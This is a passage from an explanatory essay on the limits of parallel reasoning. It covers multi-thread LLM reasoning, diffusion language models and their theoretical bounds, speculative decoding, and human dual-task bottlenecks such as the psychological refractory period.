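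The eight paths took only about 7% longer than one, partly because ParaThinker stops every path as soon as the first one finishes. Waiting for all eight would have taken longer and lowered the score to 42.5%, perhaps because the longest path then dominates the final stage. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) likewise found that a few branches run far longer than the rest, and that the majority answer usually settles long before those few finish.

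ParaThinker's gain is a scaled speedup, because the user waits about as long as before while the model does up to eight times as much reasoning. Accuracy less than doubled, which fits Denning's caution that more steps don't necessarily produce a proportionally better result.

*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) describes a method that writes one complete attempt and then branches from selected points along it. Later points often gave much better branches than early ones, which suggests that early mistakes are not the whole problem. The method matched majority voting among fully independent attempts while using 7–30% fewer tokens.

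### Threads that exchange messages

In a fork-join system, a thread can't use another thread's results until the join. *Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which threads communicate while they run. A thread can start others, send a message to any of them, wait for messages, or stop. It also keeps its own text while it waits, whereas a fork-join thread ends when it returns its result.

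They trained a small model to solve Sudoku this way, with one thread for each cell. A thread lists the values its cell could still take. If there is only one, it sends that value to the threads for the other cells in the same row, column and box, and then stops. If there are several, it waits for messages. In a 9 × 9 puzzle, one thread started with all nine values open. Messages from other threads ruled out everything except 5, so it sent out the 5.

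The message-passing model took an average of 15 seconds to work on a 9 × 9 puzzle, compared with 60 seconds for a fork-join version. Liu, Arora and colleagues could not train the fork-join version on larger grids because the parent thread has to collect every report and hand out the whole puzzle again after each round. The message-passing model solved 72% of 25 × 25 puzzles, taking about 17 minutes on each.

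With messages, the longest chain of dependent tokens grew roughly as the number of cells to the power 1.2. Without them, the power was about 1.8 for both fork-join and an ordinary chain of thought, although fork-join's chain was shorter. Doubling the number of cells made the chain about 2.3 times as long with messages and 3.5 times as long without them.

Messages between threads also help when branches try different alternatives. In a search for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, a thread reported a solution as soon as it found one, and the system stopped the other branches. A fork-join system has to wait for every branch to finish, so the gain was largest when one branch was much longer than another.

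To answer questions about long documents, each thread read one part, and a parent thread could send it follow-up questions. Two larger models did this without special training and answered 1.7 and 2.2 times faster than with a fork-join system. One was also more accurate (37.8%, against 29.7% with fork-join), and the other was about equally accurate with both systems.

Sudoku is an unusually favourable case because its rules fix in advance which cells affect each other. A player could also solve these particular puzzles by repeatedly filling in a cell that has only one possible value. Liu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that in open-ended tasks, each thread has to determine which others to contact and when. The design in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) instead gives one thread direct access to another's working memory. For example, one thread can summarize the reasoning for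 the user while another is still writing it.

### The implied serial fraction

Amdahl's formula can turn a measured speedup S on N workers into a serial fraction, measured on one worker:

s = (1/S − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

ThreadWeaver took 142 seconds on four graphics processors instead of 162 on one, so 1/S is 0.876. With N = 4, the serial fraction is (0.876 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 83%. If that fraction were a fixed property of the problems, adding processors could never make the model more than 1.2 times faster.

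But the 83% includes a lot of time not spent on dependent steps. An early version of ThreadWeaver generated thousands of traces for its own further training. Lian and colleagues found that 68% of the tokens in these traces were inside parallel blocks, with about 2.5 threads per block. If the threads in each block had been equally long, the self-measured ratio would have been 1/(0.32 + 0.68/2.5), or about 1.7. It was 1.22, largely because a block lasts as long as its longest thread. The formula counts the wait for the longest thread as serial time, along with the time spent writing the lists of parts and sending out the requests.

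The model may also miss chances to branch. When GPT-5 rewrote finished solutions, it put 77% of the tokens in parallel blocks and reached a ratio of 1.35. Not all of the difference is usable parallelism, because GPT-5 could see the whole solution and sometimes skipped steps the smaller model needed. Changing the method can help more than finding extra branches. For example, Xu and Sato's looping model solved a shuffling task in far fewer passes than there were shuffles. The problem's true span could therefore be much shorter than 83% of the sequential time.

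The implied serial fraction also varies with the task. *LatLM* (2026) describes a model that writes up to six lines of text at once and can delay a line that needs an earlier result. For lists of independent records, the model needed 33 rounds instead of 130, which implies a serial fraction of about 10%. When every line depends on the one before, the critical path includes every line.

Gustafson's argument would apply to reasoning if harder problems mainly added parallel work. In Parason's results on AIME 2024, the hard problems took 2.4 times as many total tokens as the easy ones, but their longest path was also 2.3 times as long. The ratio of total tokens to longest path stayed at about 1.7, so this model had more work to do on the hard problems but could not use many more workers. The hard group contained only six problems, though, and a model that branched differently might have found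 more parallel work in them.

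## Whether diffusion language models escape writing one token at a time

Even when a model splits its reasoning into threads, it writes each thread one token at a time. A diffusion language model instead starts from masked or noisy text and fills in many positions in each round. The most common kind, masked diffusion, starts from a row of blanks.

### Filling in the blanks

Developers train a masked diffusion model by hiding a random share of the tokens in ordinary text and having a transformer predict the hidden ones. The transformer can use the visible tokens on both sides of each gap, whereas an autoregressive model can use only the earlier ones.

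To write an answer, the model begins with the prompt followed by a fixed number of masks, perhaps 512. One forward pass gives a probability for every possible token at every masked position. The program then fills in some of these positions, such as the four where the network is most confident, or all those where its confidence is above 90%, and runs the network again on the partly completed text. In most models, a token stays in place once the program has written it.

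Diffusion language models can gain speed only by filling in several positions per round. *From Bits to Rounds* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model filling in one position per round needs as many passes as an autoregressive one, and each pass takes more computation because the network has to process the whole text again. Most practical systems also divide the text into blocks and complete each block before starting the next, so they are still autoregressive from block to block.

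### When the blanks depend on each other

Suppose the last two words of a sentence are masked, and "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely. The network gives "New" and "Los" 50% each for the first blank, and "York" and "Angeles" 50% each for the second. Both predictions are correct. But if the program fills in both blanks in the same round, it chooses each word independently, and half the time it writes "New Angeles" or "Los York". Filling in one word and then the other avoids the mistake but takes two rounds.

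The general measure of this error is the total correlation of the tokens chosen together. It is based on entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, with one bit for a choice between two equally likely options. The total correlation is the sum of the tokens' separate entropies minus the entropy of all of them taken together:

C = H(token 1) + H(token 2) + … − H(all the tokens)

In the example, each word has an entropy of one bit. The pair also has an entropy of one bit, because there are only two possible cities. The total correlation is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

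Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025) proved in *ParallelBench* that the mismatch between a model's output and the true distribution of texts is at least the total correlation within each round, summed over all rounds. With the best grouping of tokens, this minimum never rises as rounds are added, and it reaches zero at one token per round. The minimum comes from the text itself, so a larger network can't lower it.

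They worked out the total correlation for some simple operations on a list. The table uses their formulas to give the chance of a valid result for lists of five and 20 items if an ideal model writes the whole list in one round, drawing each item at random from its predictions.

| Task | Total correlation, 5 items | Valid results, 5 items | Total correlation, 20 items | Valid results, 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
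| Copy the list | 0 bits | 100% | 0 bits | 100% |
| Replace the item at a given position | 0 bits | 100% | 0 bits | 100% |
| Replace one item chosen at random | 1.3 bits | 41% | 1.4 bits | 38% |
| Shuffle the list | 4.7 bits | 3.8% | 25.4 bits | 1 in 43 million |

Even at two items per round, an ideal model would produce a valid shuffle of 20 items only 18% of the time.

Kang and colleagues then tested real models on 17 tasks: ten involving a queue of customers, five involving writing short texts, and two puzzles. LLaDA 1.5, an open diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, shuffled queues of three to six people almost perfectly at one token per round, but its accuracy fell to zero as the number of tokens per round rose. It correctly replaced the customer at a given position in these queues less than half the time, and writing more tokens at once made little difference. After further training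 on these tasks, it made the replacement correctly nearly 100% of the time, even with several tokens per round, but it still failed to shuffle in parallel.

The texts had near-perfect grammar at one token per round. With more tokens per round, grammar worsened least in paraphrases, where the original text determines much of the wording, and most in sentences built from a list of unrelated words.

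Mercury, a commercial diffusion model, reversed queues of 5 to 20 people almost perfectly, but its accuracy at shuffling dropped sharply as the queues got longer. A reversed queue is a valid shuffle, so Mercury could have passed by reversing every queue. Shuffling was harder because many orders were acceptable and the model filled in several positions at once without first selecting one order.

A shortage of serial steps is a separate problem. A Sudoku puzzle has only one solution, so the total correlation among its cells is zero however hard the puzzle is. A network could correctly fill in every cell at once if it could work out the solution in one pass. Otherwise, it needs more rounds.

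### Choosing several tokens together

Two people writing one word each of a city's name could avoid "New Angeles" by first tossing a coin to choose the city. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models*, do something similar with a small extra model that has learned which tokens tend to occur together. The program draws values for hidden variables that link the positions, then draws each token given those values. The extra model takes about three hours to train on one graphics processor and adds only about 4–5% to the running time of Dream, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model.

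The table shows Dream's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on MATH500.

| Rounds | GSM8K, Dream alone | GSM8K, with the extra model | MATH500, Dream alone | MATH500, with the extra model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 71.3% | 74.8% | 32.2% | 36.8% |
| 128 | 56.2% | 67.0% | 21.8% | 25.8% |
| 64 | 34.0% | 56.4% | 10.8% | 18.2% |

The extra model helps most when there are few rounds, but cutting the rounds from 256 to 64 still lowers the GSM8K score by 18 percentage points. On LLaDA, the extra model added at most 2.3 points to the GSM8K score at 64 rounds. It covers only about 32 tokens at a time, and Li, Shao and colleagues switch it off while at least 80% of the text is masked because it makes the predictions worse then. So it can't coordinate the earliest choices, which may affect the whole answer.

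### Confidence and the number of rounds

Many programs limit the error by filling in only positions where the network is nearly certain. Fu and colleagues worked out how much this caution limits how many tokens a program can write at once. Under the rule they analyse, the program may write k tokens in a round only if each has a probability of at least 1 − f/(k + 1), where f is a setting of at most 1. With f = 1, the program can write one token if its probability is at least 50%, nine if each is at least 90%, or 99 if each is at least 99%.

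A token with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so nearly certain tokens carry almost none. The single token at 50% carries one bit, the nine at 90% together carry 1.37 bits, and the 99 at 99% carry 1.44. A round can't determine more than about 1.44 bits, however many tokens the program writes.

Let I be the information in the whole text, measured with natural logarithms (one unit is 1.44 bits), n the number of tokens, and ε the total error from treating tokens as independent. Fu and colleagues proved that the number of rounds R satisfies

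R ≥ max( I / ln[(n + 1)/((1 − f)n + 1)], (I − ε)/f )

For a text of 512 tokens that contains 144 bits of information, I is 100. With f = 1 and a negligible error, the second term gives a minimum of 100 rounds. The first term applies at any error, but its minimum is only about 16 rounds.

This bound applies to the cautious rule, not to diffusion models in general. When no position is certain enough, real programs fill in the most certain one anyway, and the bound excludes those rounds. In a test of LLaDA on GSM8K with f = 0.4, they made up 23.5% of all rounds but settled 66.7% of the information.

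Filling in one uncertain token can make many others nearly certain. In a short program that uses one variable in three places, the network may give the names "ans" and "result" similar probabilities, but once one place is filled, the same name becomes nearly certain in the other two. Fu and colleagues' method tries several uncertain tokens side by side and keeps the one that makes the most other positions nearly certain. On four benchmarks it needed 26–61% fewer rounds than the cautious rule for similar accuracy, though some rounds required extra work.

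### Back to left-to-right order

A masked diffusion model can fill in positions in any order, but the position it is most confident about is usually the next one in the text. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?*, let two models choose their own order and counted how often they filled in the leftmost blank. LLaDA did so 73% of the time and Dream 92%. Training on long chains of thought raised these figures to 81% and 93%. Fast-dLLM, a method for speeding up diffusion models, raised the original figures to 87% and 94%. Filling in positions at random instead sharply reduced accuracy on mathematics problems.

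Li, Muhtar and colleagues mainly blame the training data. They found that web text and worked mathematics solutions are both much easier to predict given the preceding passages, and that this dependence grows towards the end of the solutions. Dream also started out as an autoregressive model, which may help explain its higher figure. But worked solutions may be in this order because each step needs the one before, and these measurements can't show whether the order is necessary or just how people usually write.

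To address this, they trained both models on about 103,000 examples that each contain several independent solutions followed by a summary. The trained models fill in three solutions at once. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same solutions in ordinary sequential form. The table shows Dream's accuracy on GSM8K.

| Tokens per round | Original model | Trained on sequential solutions | Trained on parallel solutions |
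|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.9% | 78.0% | 83.6% |
| 2 | 58.5% | 66.8% | 79.2% |
| 3 | 49.4% | 56.9% | 70.9% |
| 4 | 35.0% | 46.5% | 60.9% |

When the number of tokens per round rose from one to four, the score fell 23 points for the model with parallel training and 32 for the one with sequential training. For LLaDA, the advantage of parallel training at four tokens per round was only two points. Part of Dream's gain comes from trial parallelism, because three solutions scored 83.6% and a single solution scored 75.4% with the same total number of tokens. Each of the three solutions still has its own chain of steps.

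Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested eight diffusion models of up to 100 billion parameters on 58 benchmarks. The diffusion models were less accurate overall than autoregressive models of similar size, and those that came closest used small blocks. One of them, OpenPangu-7B-Diffusion, was most accurate when it used blocks of four tokens and wrote one token per round, which gave up nearly all the parallelism.

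Zhong and colleagues measured order and parallelism separately, since a model can work from left to right and still write several tokens per round. Their measure of order is 1 if a model writes strictly from left to right and about 0 if the order is unrelated to position. The largest model scored above 0.8 within blocks for mathematics, reasoning and code. The tokens it wrote in the same round were mostly line breaks, punctuation, brackets and stock phrases. It wrote more tokens per round in correct answers than in wrong ones, and in correct mathematics answers the number per round rose as the solution progressed.

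The order does change when a different one suits the task. On Sudoku, the diffusion models tended to fill in the easier cells first, wherever they were in the grid.

### Two theorems about serial steps

Liu and colleagues proved that a diffusion model whose network has a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, even with unlimited rounds. On the usual assumptions, such a model could not follow the conjuror's cups. Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, proved that masked diffusion can solve every problem that a transformer with a chain of thought can, including following the cups. The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the output and the training.

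Liu and colleagues consider a model that refines an answer of fixed size, such as one token, while the question can be any length. They use an earlier result that the error of a well-trained diffusion model after T rounds is at most proportional to d/T, where d measures how many independent ways the answer can vary. A fixed answer size keeps d fixed, so a fixed number of rounds is enough to reach any required accuracy. Each round passes through a fixed number of layers, so the total number of layers is also fixed, however long the question is. Liu and colleagues say the theorem doesn't apply if d grows with the problem, or if the network is poorly trained or trained for a different objective.

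Svete and Sabharwal let the model write in a workspace that grows with the input, and let it choose which positions to fill in. The model can then imitate a chain of thought by writing one token per round. For a chain of T tokens on an input of N tokens, this takes T rounds and a workspace of T + (N + T)² positions. The construction uses most of this space to make a network that attends in both directions behave like one that attends only backwards.

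With only one masked position for the answer, a model following the cups has nowhere to note where the ball is after each swap.

Another of Svete and Sabharwal's theorems shows why training matters. If the program chooses positions at random and the network predicts every masked token perfectly, extra rounds add nothing to what the model can compute in a single pass. A random order sometimes starts with the final answer, so the network must be able to give that answer without intermediate results. A model that chooses its own order can do the easy steps first, so its network never has to predict the answer from the question alone.

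Svete and Sabharwal also proved that diffusion needs far fewer rounds than a chain of thought needs steps for anything a finite-state machine can do. By combining shuffles in pairs, a diffusion model can process 1,024 of them in ten rounds, while a chain of thought would take about 1,000 steps. The workspace only needs to be about as long as the input.

More generally, masked diffusion can solve exactly the problems in NC if the number of rounds grows no faster than a fixed power of log n and the workspace no faster than a fixed power of n. It therefore can't make an inherently serial problem parallel. Svete and Sabharwal expect an ordinary chain of thought to be more efficient for problems such as evaluating circuits, because a diffusion model does more work in each round.

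Their proofs show that suitable networks exist, but they suspect transformers would have difficulty learning to choose positions as the proofs require. Evidence from real models is also unclear. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model did about as well with 32 rounds as with 1,024, which suggests that the extra rounds compute little. But the original Dream model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 68.9% to 35.0% when Li, Muhtar and colleagues cut the rounds from 1,024 to 256. The drop could come from having too few serial steps or from choosing tokens independently when they depend on each other.

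### Guessing ahead and checking

Autoregressive models can also produce several tokens per pass. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens. The large model can check the whole draft in a single pass because the drafted tokens are already available as input, like those in a prompt. The program keeps the tokens before the first one that fails the check, replaces the failed token, and starts a new draft. With the standard checking rule, every text is exactly as likely as if the large model had written it alone. In multi-token prediction, the large model makes the draft itself, using extra outputs that predict tokens further ahead.

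If each drafted token has an 80% chance of being accepted, a draft of four tokens yields an average of 3.4 tokens per pass of the large model, and a draft of unlimited length would yield five. Amdahl's law gives the same ceiling for a serial fraction of 20%, which here is the share of tokens that are drafted incorrectly. Time spent drafting lowers the gain further.

Like diffusion, speculative decoding works best on predictable text. But its large model checks each token against the ones before it, so it would reject "New Angeles", whereas most masked diffusion models can't change either word once both are in place.

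*Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) describes a model that can write one token at a time, use diffusion, or draft and check its own text. The paper reports better accuracy and speed than the leading open autoregressive and diffusion models on a wide range of benchmarks. It also estimates that diffusion could run much faster with an ideal choice of which tokens to fill in each round.

### Speed and quality in late 2026

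By 2026 the best diffusion models were very fast. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a diffusion version of a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model from Google. The model writes a block of 256 tokens in about 12 passes, or roughly 21 tokens per pass. It is faster than autoregressive Gemma 4 models of every size, even when they use multi-token prediction. Its developers present it as the best available combination of speed and quality, which does not mean it has the best quality.

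Smaller experiments show that more rounds improve quality but slow down writing. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) compares ways of writing 256 tokens on the same hardware and measures quality by perplexity (lower is better). With eight rounds, its diffusion model wrote 1,800 tokens per second, about the same as speculative decoding at 1,850, but its perplexity was 35.4, compared with 28.9 for speculative decoding. With 32 rounds, it wrote 450 tokens per second, slower than ordinary autoregressive writing. With 64 rounds, its perplexity improved to 27.5, but it was even slower.

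*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes whether diffusion can make models more capable as well as faster as an open question. It points out that a diffusion model can improve an answer by spending more rounds on the same text, whereas an autoregressive model has to write more text.

Using fewer passes also reduces the number of serial steps available for reasoning. If a network has 50 layers, writing 256 tokens in 12 passes runs 600 layers in sequence, while writing them one at a time runs 12,800. The difference doesn't matter for brackets and stock phrases, but a calculation with thousands of dependent steps would need more passes, or more layers run in each pass. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) repeats some of the layers within each pass, which raised accuracy on GSM8K by up to 8.5 points over a diffusion model of the same size.

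## The serial stage in human thought

The brain, like a transformer, does much of its work in parallel. Millions of cells in each eye respond to light at the same time. But people who have to make two simple decisions at almost the same moment are slower to make the second. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. According to *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance*, it can last half a second or more, enough to add about seven metres to the stopping distance of a car at 30 miles per hour.

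### Two signals, two responses

In the standard experiment, a person has to respond quickly to each of two signals, and the experimenter varies the short gap between them. For example, the person might press one of two keys with the left hand to show whether a tone is high or low, and one of two keys with the right hand to show whether a number is large or small. The tasks usually involve different senses and different hands, so that no sense or hand has to handle both.

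The usual explanation divides each task into perception, choice and movement. Perception and movement can overlap with any stage of the other task, but the brain makes only one choice at a time. The choice stage is therefore called the central bottleneck.

Suppose perception takes 150 milliseconds (ms), choice takes 200 ms and movement takes 150 ms, and the second signal comes 50 ms after the first. The table shows all times in ms from the first signal.

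| | First task | Second task, done alone | Second task, after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0–150 | 50–200 | 50–200 |
| Waiting | none | none | 200–350 |
| Choice | 150–350 | 200–400 | 350–550 |
| Movement | 350–500 | 400–550 | 550–700 |

The second response comes at 700 ms instead of 550, a delay of 150 ms. Each extra millisecond between the signals shortens the delay by a millisecond. With a gap of 200 ms or more, the first choice has finished by the time the second task needs the choice stage, so there is no delay.

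### Finding the stage that queues

Because a delay alone doesn't show which stage is responsible, experimenters make one stage of one task harder and see which responses slow down. The table shows what the model predicts if a stage takes 50 ms longer.

| Stage lengthened by 50 ms | First response | Second response, 50 ms gap | Second response, 500 ms gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First perception | +50 | +50 | 0 |
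| First choice | +50 | +50 | 0 |
| First movement | +50 | 0 | 0 |
| Second perception | 0 | 0 | +50 |
| Second choice | 0 | +50 | +50 |
| Second movement | 0 | +50 | +50 |

When the gap between signals is short, slower perception of the second signal doesn't delay the second response, because the second task would have been waiting for the choice stage anyway. A slower first movement doesn't delay the second task either, because the choice stage is already free by then. Choice is the only stage that delays the second task when it is slowed in the first, and also adds its full extra time when it is slowed in the second.

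Sigman and Dehaene (2005), in *Parsing a Cognitive Task*, tested all six predictions. Participants judged whether a number was larger or smaller than 45 and whether a tone was high or low, with the number and tone presented up to about a second apart. Sixteen people did the number task first and another 16 did the tone task first. Sigman and Dehaene made perception harder by spelling the number out as a word, made the choice harder by using numbers within 12 of 45, and lengthened the movement by asking for two taps instead of one.

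| Change to the number task | Number task first: number response | Number task first: tone response, short gap | Number task second: number response, short gap | Number task second: number response, long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelled-out number | +74 ms | +87 ms | no clear effect | +68 ms |
| Number close to 45 | +91 ms | +100 ms | +86 ms | +92 ms |
| Two taps | +175 ms | no clear effect | +255 ms | +215 ms |

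The results match the predictions for perception, choice and movement in turn. Sigman and Dehaene also estimated that in the easiest version of the number task, the central stage took 550 ms and perception and movement together took 180 ms. Someone who overlapped everything except the central stage in a long series of such tasks would finish at most 1.33 times as fast (730/550) as someone who did them one at a time.

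When the signals were more than a second apart, people responded more slowly to a task when it came first than when it came second, which a queue can't explain. The number response took 756 ms when that task came first and 678 ms when it came second, and the difference was larger for the tone. Sigman and Dehaene suggest that people need extra time to prepare for two tasks in a set order.

Choosing a response may not be the only bottleneck. Szameitat, Vanloo and Müller (2016), in *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance*, studied people who pressed one key whenever they heard a syllable and another whenever they saw a face. Neither task required a choice, but the second response was still late. Earlier researchers had attributed this kind of delay to a second bottleneck in starting a movement.

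### A router between processors

The choice stage in these experiments has to connect parts of the brain that don't normally work together. Nobody is born with a link from "larger than 45" to the right index finger. *The Brain's Router* (Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues, 2010) simulates a network of about 20,000 neurons that makes such connections temporarily. Sensory neurons detect the signals, motor neurons produce the responses, and "router" neurons between them can link any signal to any response. Another group of neurons stores the instructions for each task and switches on the routes it needs.

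Router neurons add up noisy input over time and trigger a response only when their activity reaches a threshold. Some of the connections involved act slowly, over about 100 ms. The network then has to shut down the first route before it opens the next. Zylberberg and colleagues estimate that each step in such a chain takes 100 to 500 ms, which would allow two to ten steps a second.

When two signals arrived close together, the sensory neurons processed both at once, then held the second in short-term memory until the router was free. The simulated response times followed the same pattern as those of Sigman and Dehaene's participants. If another image replaced the second signal after 100 ms, the memory often faded before the router was free, and when the two signals were 50 ms apart, the network responded correctly only about half the time.

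Zylberberg and colleagues built competition between tasks into the simulation, so it doesn't explain why the router has to be serial. The neurons that store one task's instructions suppress those that store the other's, even though the two tasks don't conflict. The researchers give two reasons why a real brain might work this way. First, some tasks do conflict, and a general rule of one task at a time prevents mistakes. Second, a brain that can perform a vast number of tasks can't set aside separate neurons for each route. If each route is instead a pattern across many shared neurons, two patterns at once would blend into a third that might link a signal to the wrong response.

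### Sharing, strategy and switching

According to capacity-sharing theories, the brain can make two choices at once, but each goes more slowly. Suppose both signals in the earlier timeline arrive together and each choice runs at half speed. Each choice then takes 400 ms instead of 200, and both responses come at 700 ms. If the choices are made one after the other, the responses come at 500 and 700 ms. Equal sharing therefore delays the first response without making the second any earlier.

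This gives people a reason to take the tasks in turn even if they don't have to. A third theory holds that they do so by choice, mainly to avoid mixing up the tasks. As Otermans, Parton and Szameitat (2021) note in *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking*, hardly anyone disputes that people work serially in these experiments, but there is less agreement on whether they have to.

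If the two tasks share capacity, the first response should also be slower at short gaps. Hirsch, Koch and Bock (2026), in *Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts*, found this in 44 people, whose first response took 1,063 ms at a gap of 50 ms and 967 ms at a gap of two seconds. But the participants also made fewer errors at the short gap, so they may have been slower only because they were more careful.

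The main aim of that study was to separate choosing a response from switching to a new task. Participants classified digits as odd or even and letters as vowels or consonants, and the second task differed from the first in half the trials. Switching tasks slowed the second response by 118 ms on average. This delay was about the same at every gap between the tasks, though it should have been smaller at short gaps if people could prepare for the new task while waiting for the choice stage. Hirsch and colleagues offer two explanations. Switching and choosing may rely on separate processes, or they may share a limited resource and the switch may have to wait until the first choice is finished. Either way, people who alternate between two problems seem to lose time to the switch as well as the wait.

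Recordings of brain activity suggest that the queue is less orderly than the timeline implies. In *Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference*, den Otter, Dame and colleagues (2026) reanalysed scalp recordings from 24 people. They trained a neural network to recognize the start of perception, choice and response in trials with signals 1.2 seconds apart, then applied it to trials with a gap of 0.3 seconds. The same operations appeared in both, but at the short gap their order varied between people and from trial to trial, and this order helped predict speed and accuracy. This is evidence against a fixed schedule, but weaker evidence that two choices can run at full speed together, because the method detects when each operation starts but not when it ends.

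### What practice changes

Van Selst, Ruthruff and Johnston (1999), in *Can Practice Eliminate the Psychological Refractory Period Effect?*, trained six people for 36 sessions. The first task was to respond aloud to a sound, and the second was to press a key in response to something on a screen. In the first session, the second response was 353 ms slower when the sound and the screen item were close together in time than when they were far apart. By the end, the difference had shrunk to about 40 ms, and for one person it had disappeared.

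The bottleneck can remain even when performance is near-perfect. If practice shortens the choice stage in the earlier timeline from 200 ms to 50 ms, the first choice ends at 200 ms. With a gap of 50 ms, the second task reaches the choice stage at that same moment, so it isn't delayed even though the brain still makes one choice at a time. Van Selst and colleagues also made individual stages harder, as Sigman and Dehaene later did, and the pattern of delays still fitted a queue.

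In *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, Schumacher and colleagues (2001) found that after fairly modest practice, at least some participants did two simple tasks together almost as well as separately. Sigman and Dehaene accept that such cases exist, and suggest that heavily practised responses may bypass the decision stage. Practice may also reduce the delay from switching between tasks. *A mechanism underlying improved dual-task performance after practice* describes how people may learn to load the rules for both tasks into memory at the start, so they don't have to load them between the two choices.

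All these explanations depend on repeating the same few responses many times. Researchers have less opportunity for that, because a step rehearsed thousands of times is unlikely to be the difficult part of a new problem.

### Why a brain with billions of neurons would queue

A shortage of neurons probably does not cause the bottleneck. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, point to a simulated circuit that makes simple decisions with only 2,000 neurons. Hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of the brain's outer layer. Zheng and Meister conclude that nobody has convincingly identified which resource runs out.

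Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and their colleagues propose that the limit comes from reusing the same representations for many tasks. A representation is a pattern of activity that stands for something, such as a colour. Suppose someone sees the word "red" printed in green ink and has to name the ink aloud while pressing a key for the word. The two tasks use different features of the image and different muscles. But if both go through the same neurons for colours, the ink activates "green" while the word activates "red", and nothing indicates which colour is meant for the voice and which for the hand. Doing the tasks one at a time avoids this confusion.

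Two separate sets of colour neurons would also avoid it, but each set would have to learn about colours from scratch. In *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures* (2017), Musslick, Saxe and colleagues used mathematical analysis and simulated neural networks to show that networks that share representations between related tasks learn them faster but are worse at doing them at the same time. In *Multitasking versus Multiplexing* (2014), Feng, Schwemmer and colleagues found that even modest overlap between tasks sharply limits how many a network can carry out at once, almost regardless of the network's size.

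Musslick and Cohen (2021) argue in *Rationalizing Constraints on the Capacity for Cognitive Control* that working serially may be a reasonable trade-off for learning quickly and applying old knowledge to new tasks. On this theory, practice helps because enough training on a particular pair of tasks could give each its own pathway. The evidence so far comes mostly from artificial networks. It shows that such a trade-off would produce a bottleneck like the human one, but not that the human one arose this way.

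### From half a second to an afternoon

The tasks in these experiments take about a second or less, while planning an experiment or proving a theorem can take months. Extending the results to deliberate thought requires evidence from tasks with several steps.

In *The Cognitive Architecture for Chaining of Two Mental Operations*, Sackur and Dehaene (2009) studied a chain of reasoning close to the shortest possible. Participants added two to a digit, or subtracted two from it, and then compared the result with five. They did the steps roughly in order, but the comparison began before the arithmetic had finished. This overlap didn't help, because the comparison at first used the original digit instead of the result. Participants could do either operation alone on a digit shown too briefly to see consciously, but they couldn't chain the two.

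Longer reasoning also requires holding intermediate results in mind, which seems to compete with making choices. Otermans and colleagues showed 30 people five to seven letters, gave them a series of quick tasks, and then asked for the letters in order. People remembered fewer letters after doing two tasks at a time than after doing one. The researchers start from a theory in which attention goes entirely to one thing at a time and memories fade unless attention returns to refresh them. On this theory, coordinating two tasks takes up attention that would otherwise keep the letters in memory. If the theory is right, someone following two lines of argument would have to keep returning to each to avoid forgetting it.

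Chess provides evidence from skilled thinking that lasts minutes. A player who could follow several lines of play at once would have a great advantage under time pressure. But according to Zheng and Meister, even grandmasters consider moves one at a time. The parallel part of their skill is probably recognizing which few moves are worth considering.

Many scientists report that a solution came to them while they were doing something else, which might mean that the brain works on one problem unconsciously while the person thinks about another. *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) reviewed experiments on this question. On average, people did better after putting a problem aside, especially if it had many possible answers. Demanding activities during the break reduced the benefit, as would be expected if the unconscious work needed the same central stage as those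 activities. But a break can also help without any unconscious work, by letting people rest or forget a misleading first idea.

A stronger claim is that people choose better between complicated options, such as cars with many features, when they are distracted than when they think about the choice. Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) tested this with 399 people in *On Making the Right Choice* and found no advantage from distraction. The brain does a great deal unconsciously, including recognizing faces and retrieving memories, but there is little evidence that it can unconsciously work through a long chain of new steps while the person consciously works through another.

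### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister estimate that people take in or act on only about ten bits of information per second, while their senses collect about a billion. An expert typist makes ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits per second. To check whether slow fingers are the limit, Zheng and Meister looked at people who study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. One champion took in the arrangement, about 65 bits, in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second.

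The estimate is rough, since the paper's table runs from about five bits per second for memorizing binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects. But even a tenfold error would matter little next to the hundred-million-fold gap between the information rates of the senses and behaviour.

The figure also depends on what counts as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure covers only differences that change the outcome of a task, such as which key someone presses, but not slight differences in how hard they press it. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble, and that the rate would be vastly higher with them included. For conscious tasks, however, Sauerbrei called the argument "pretty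 airtight".

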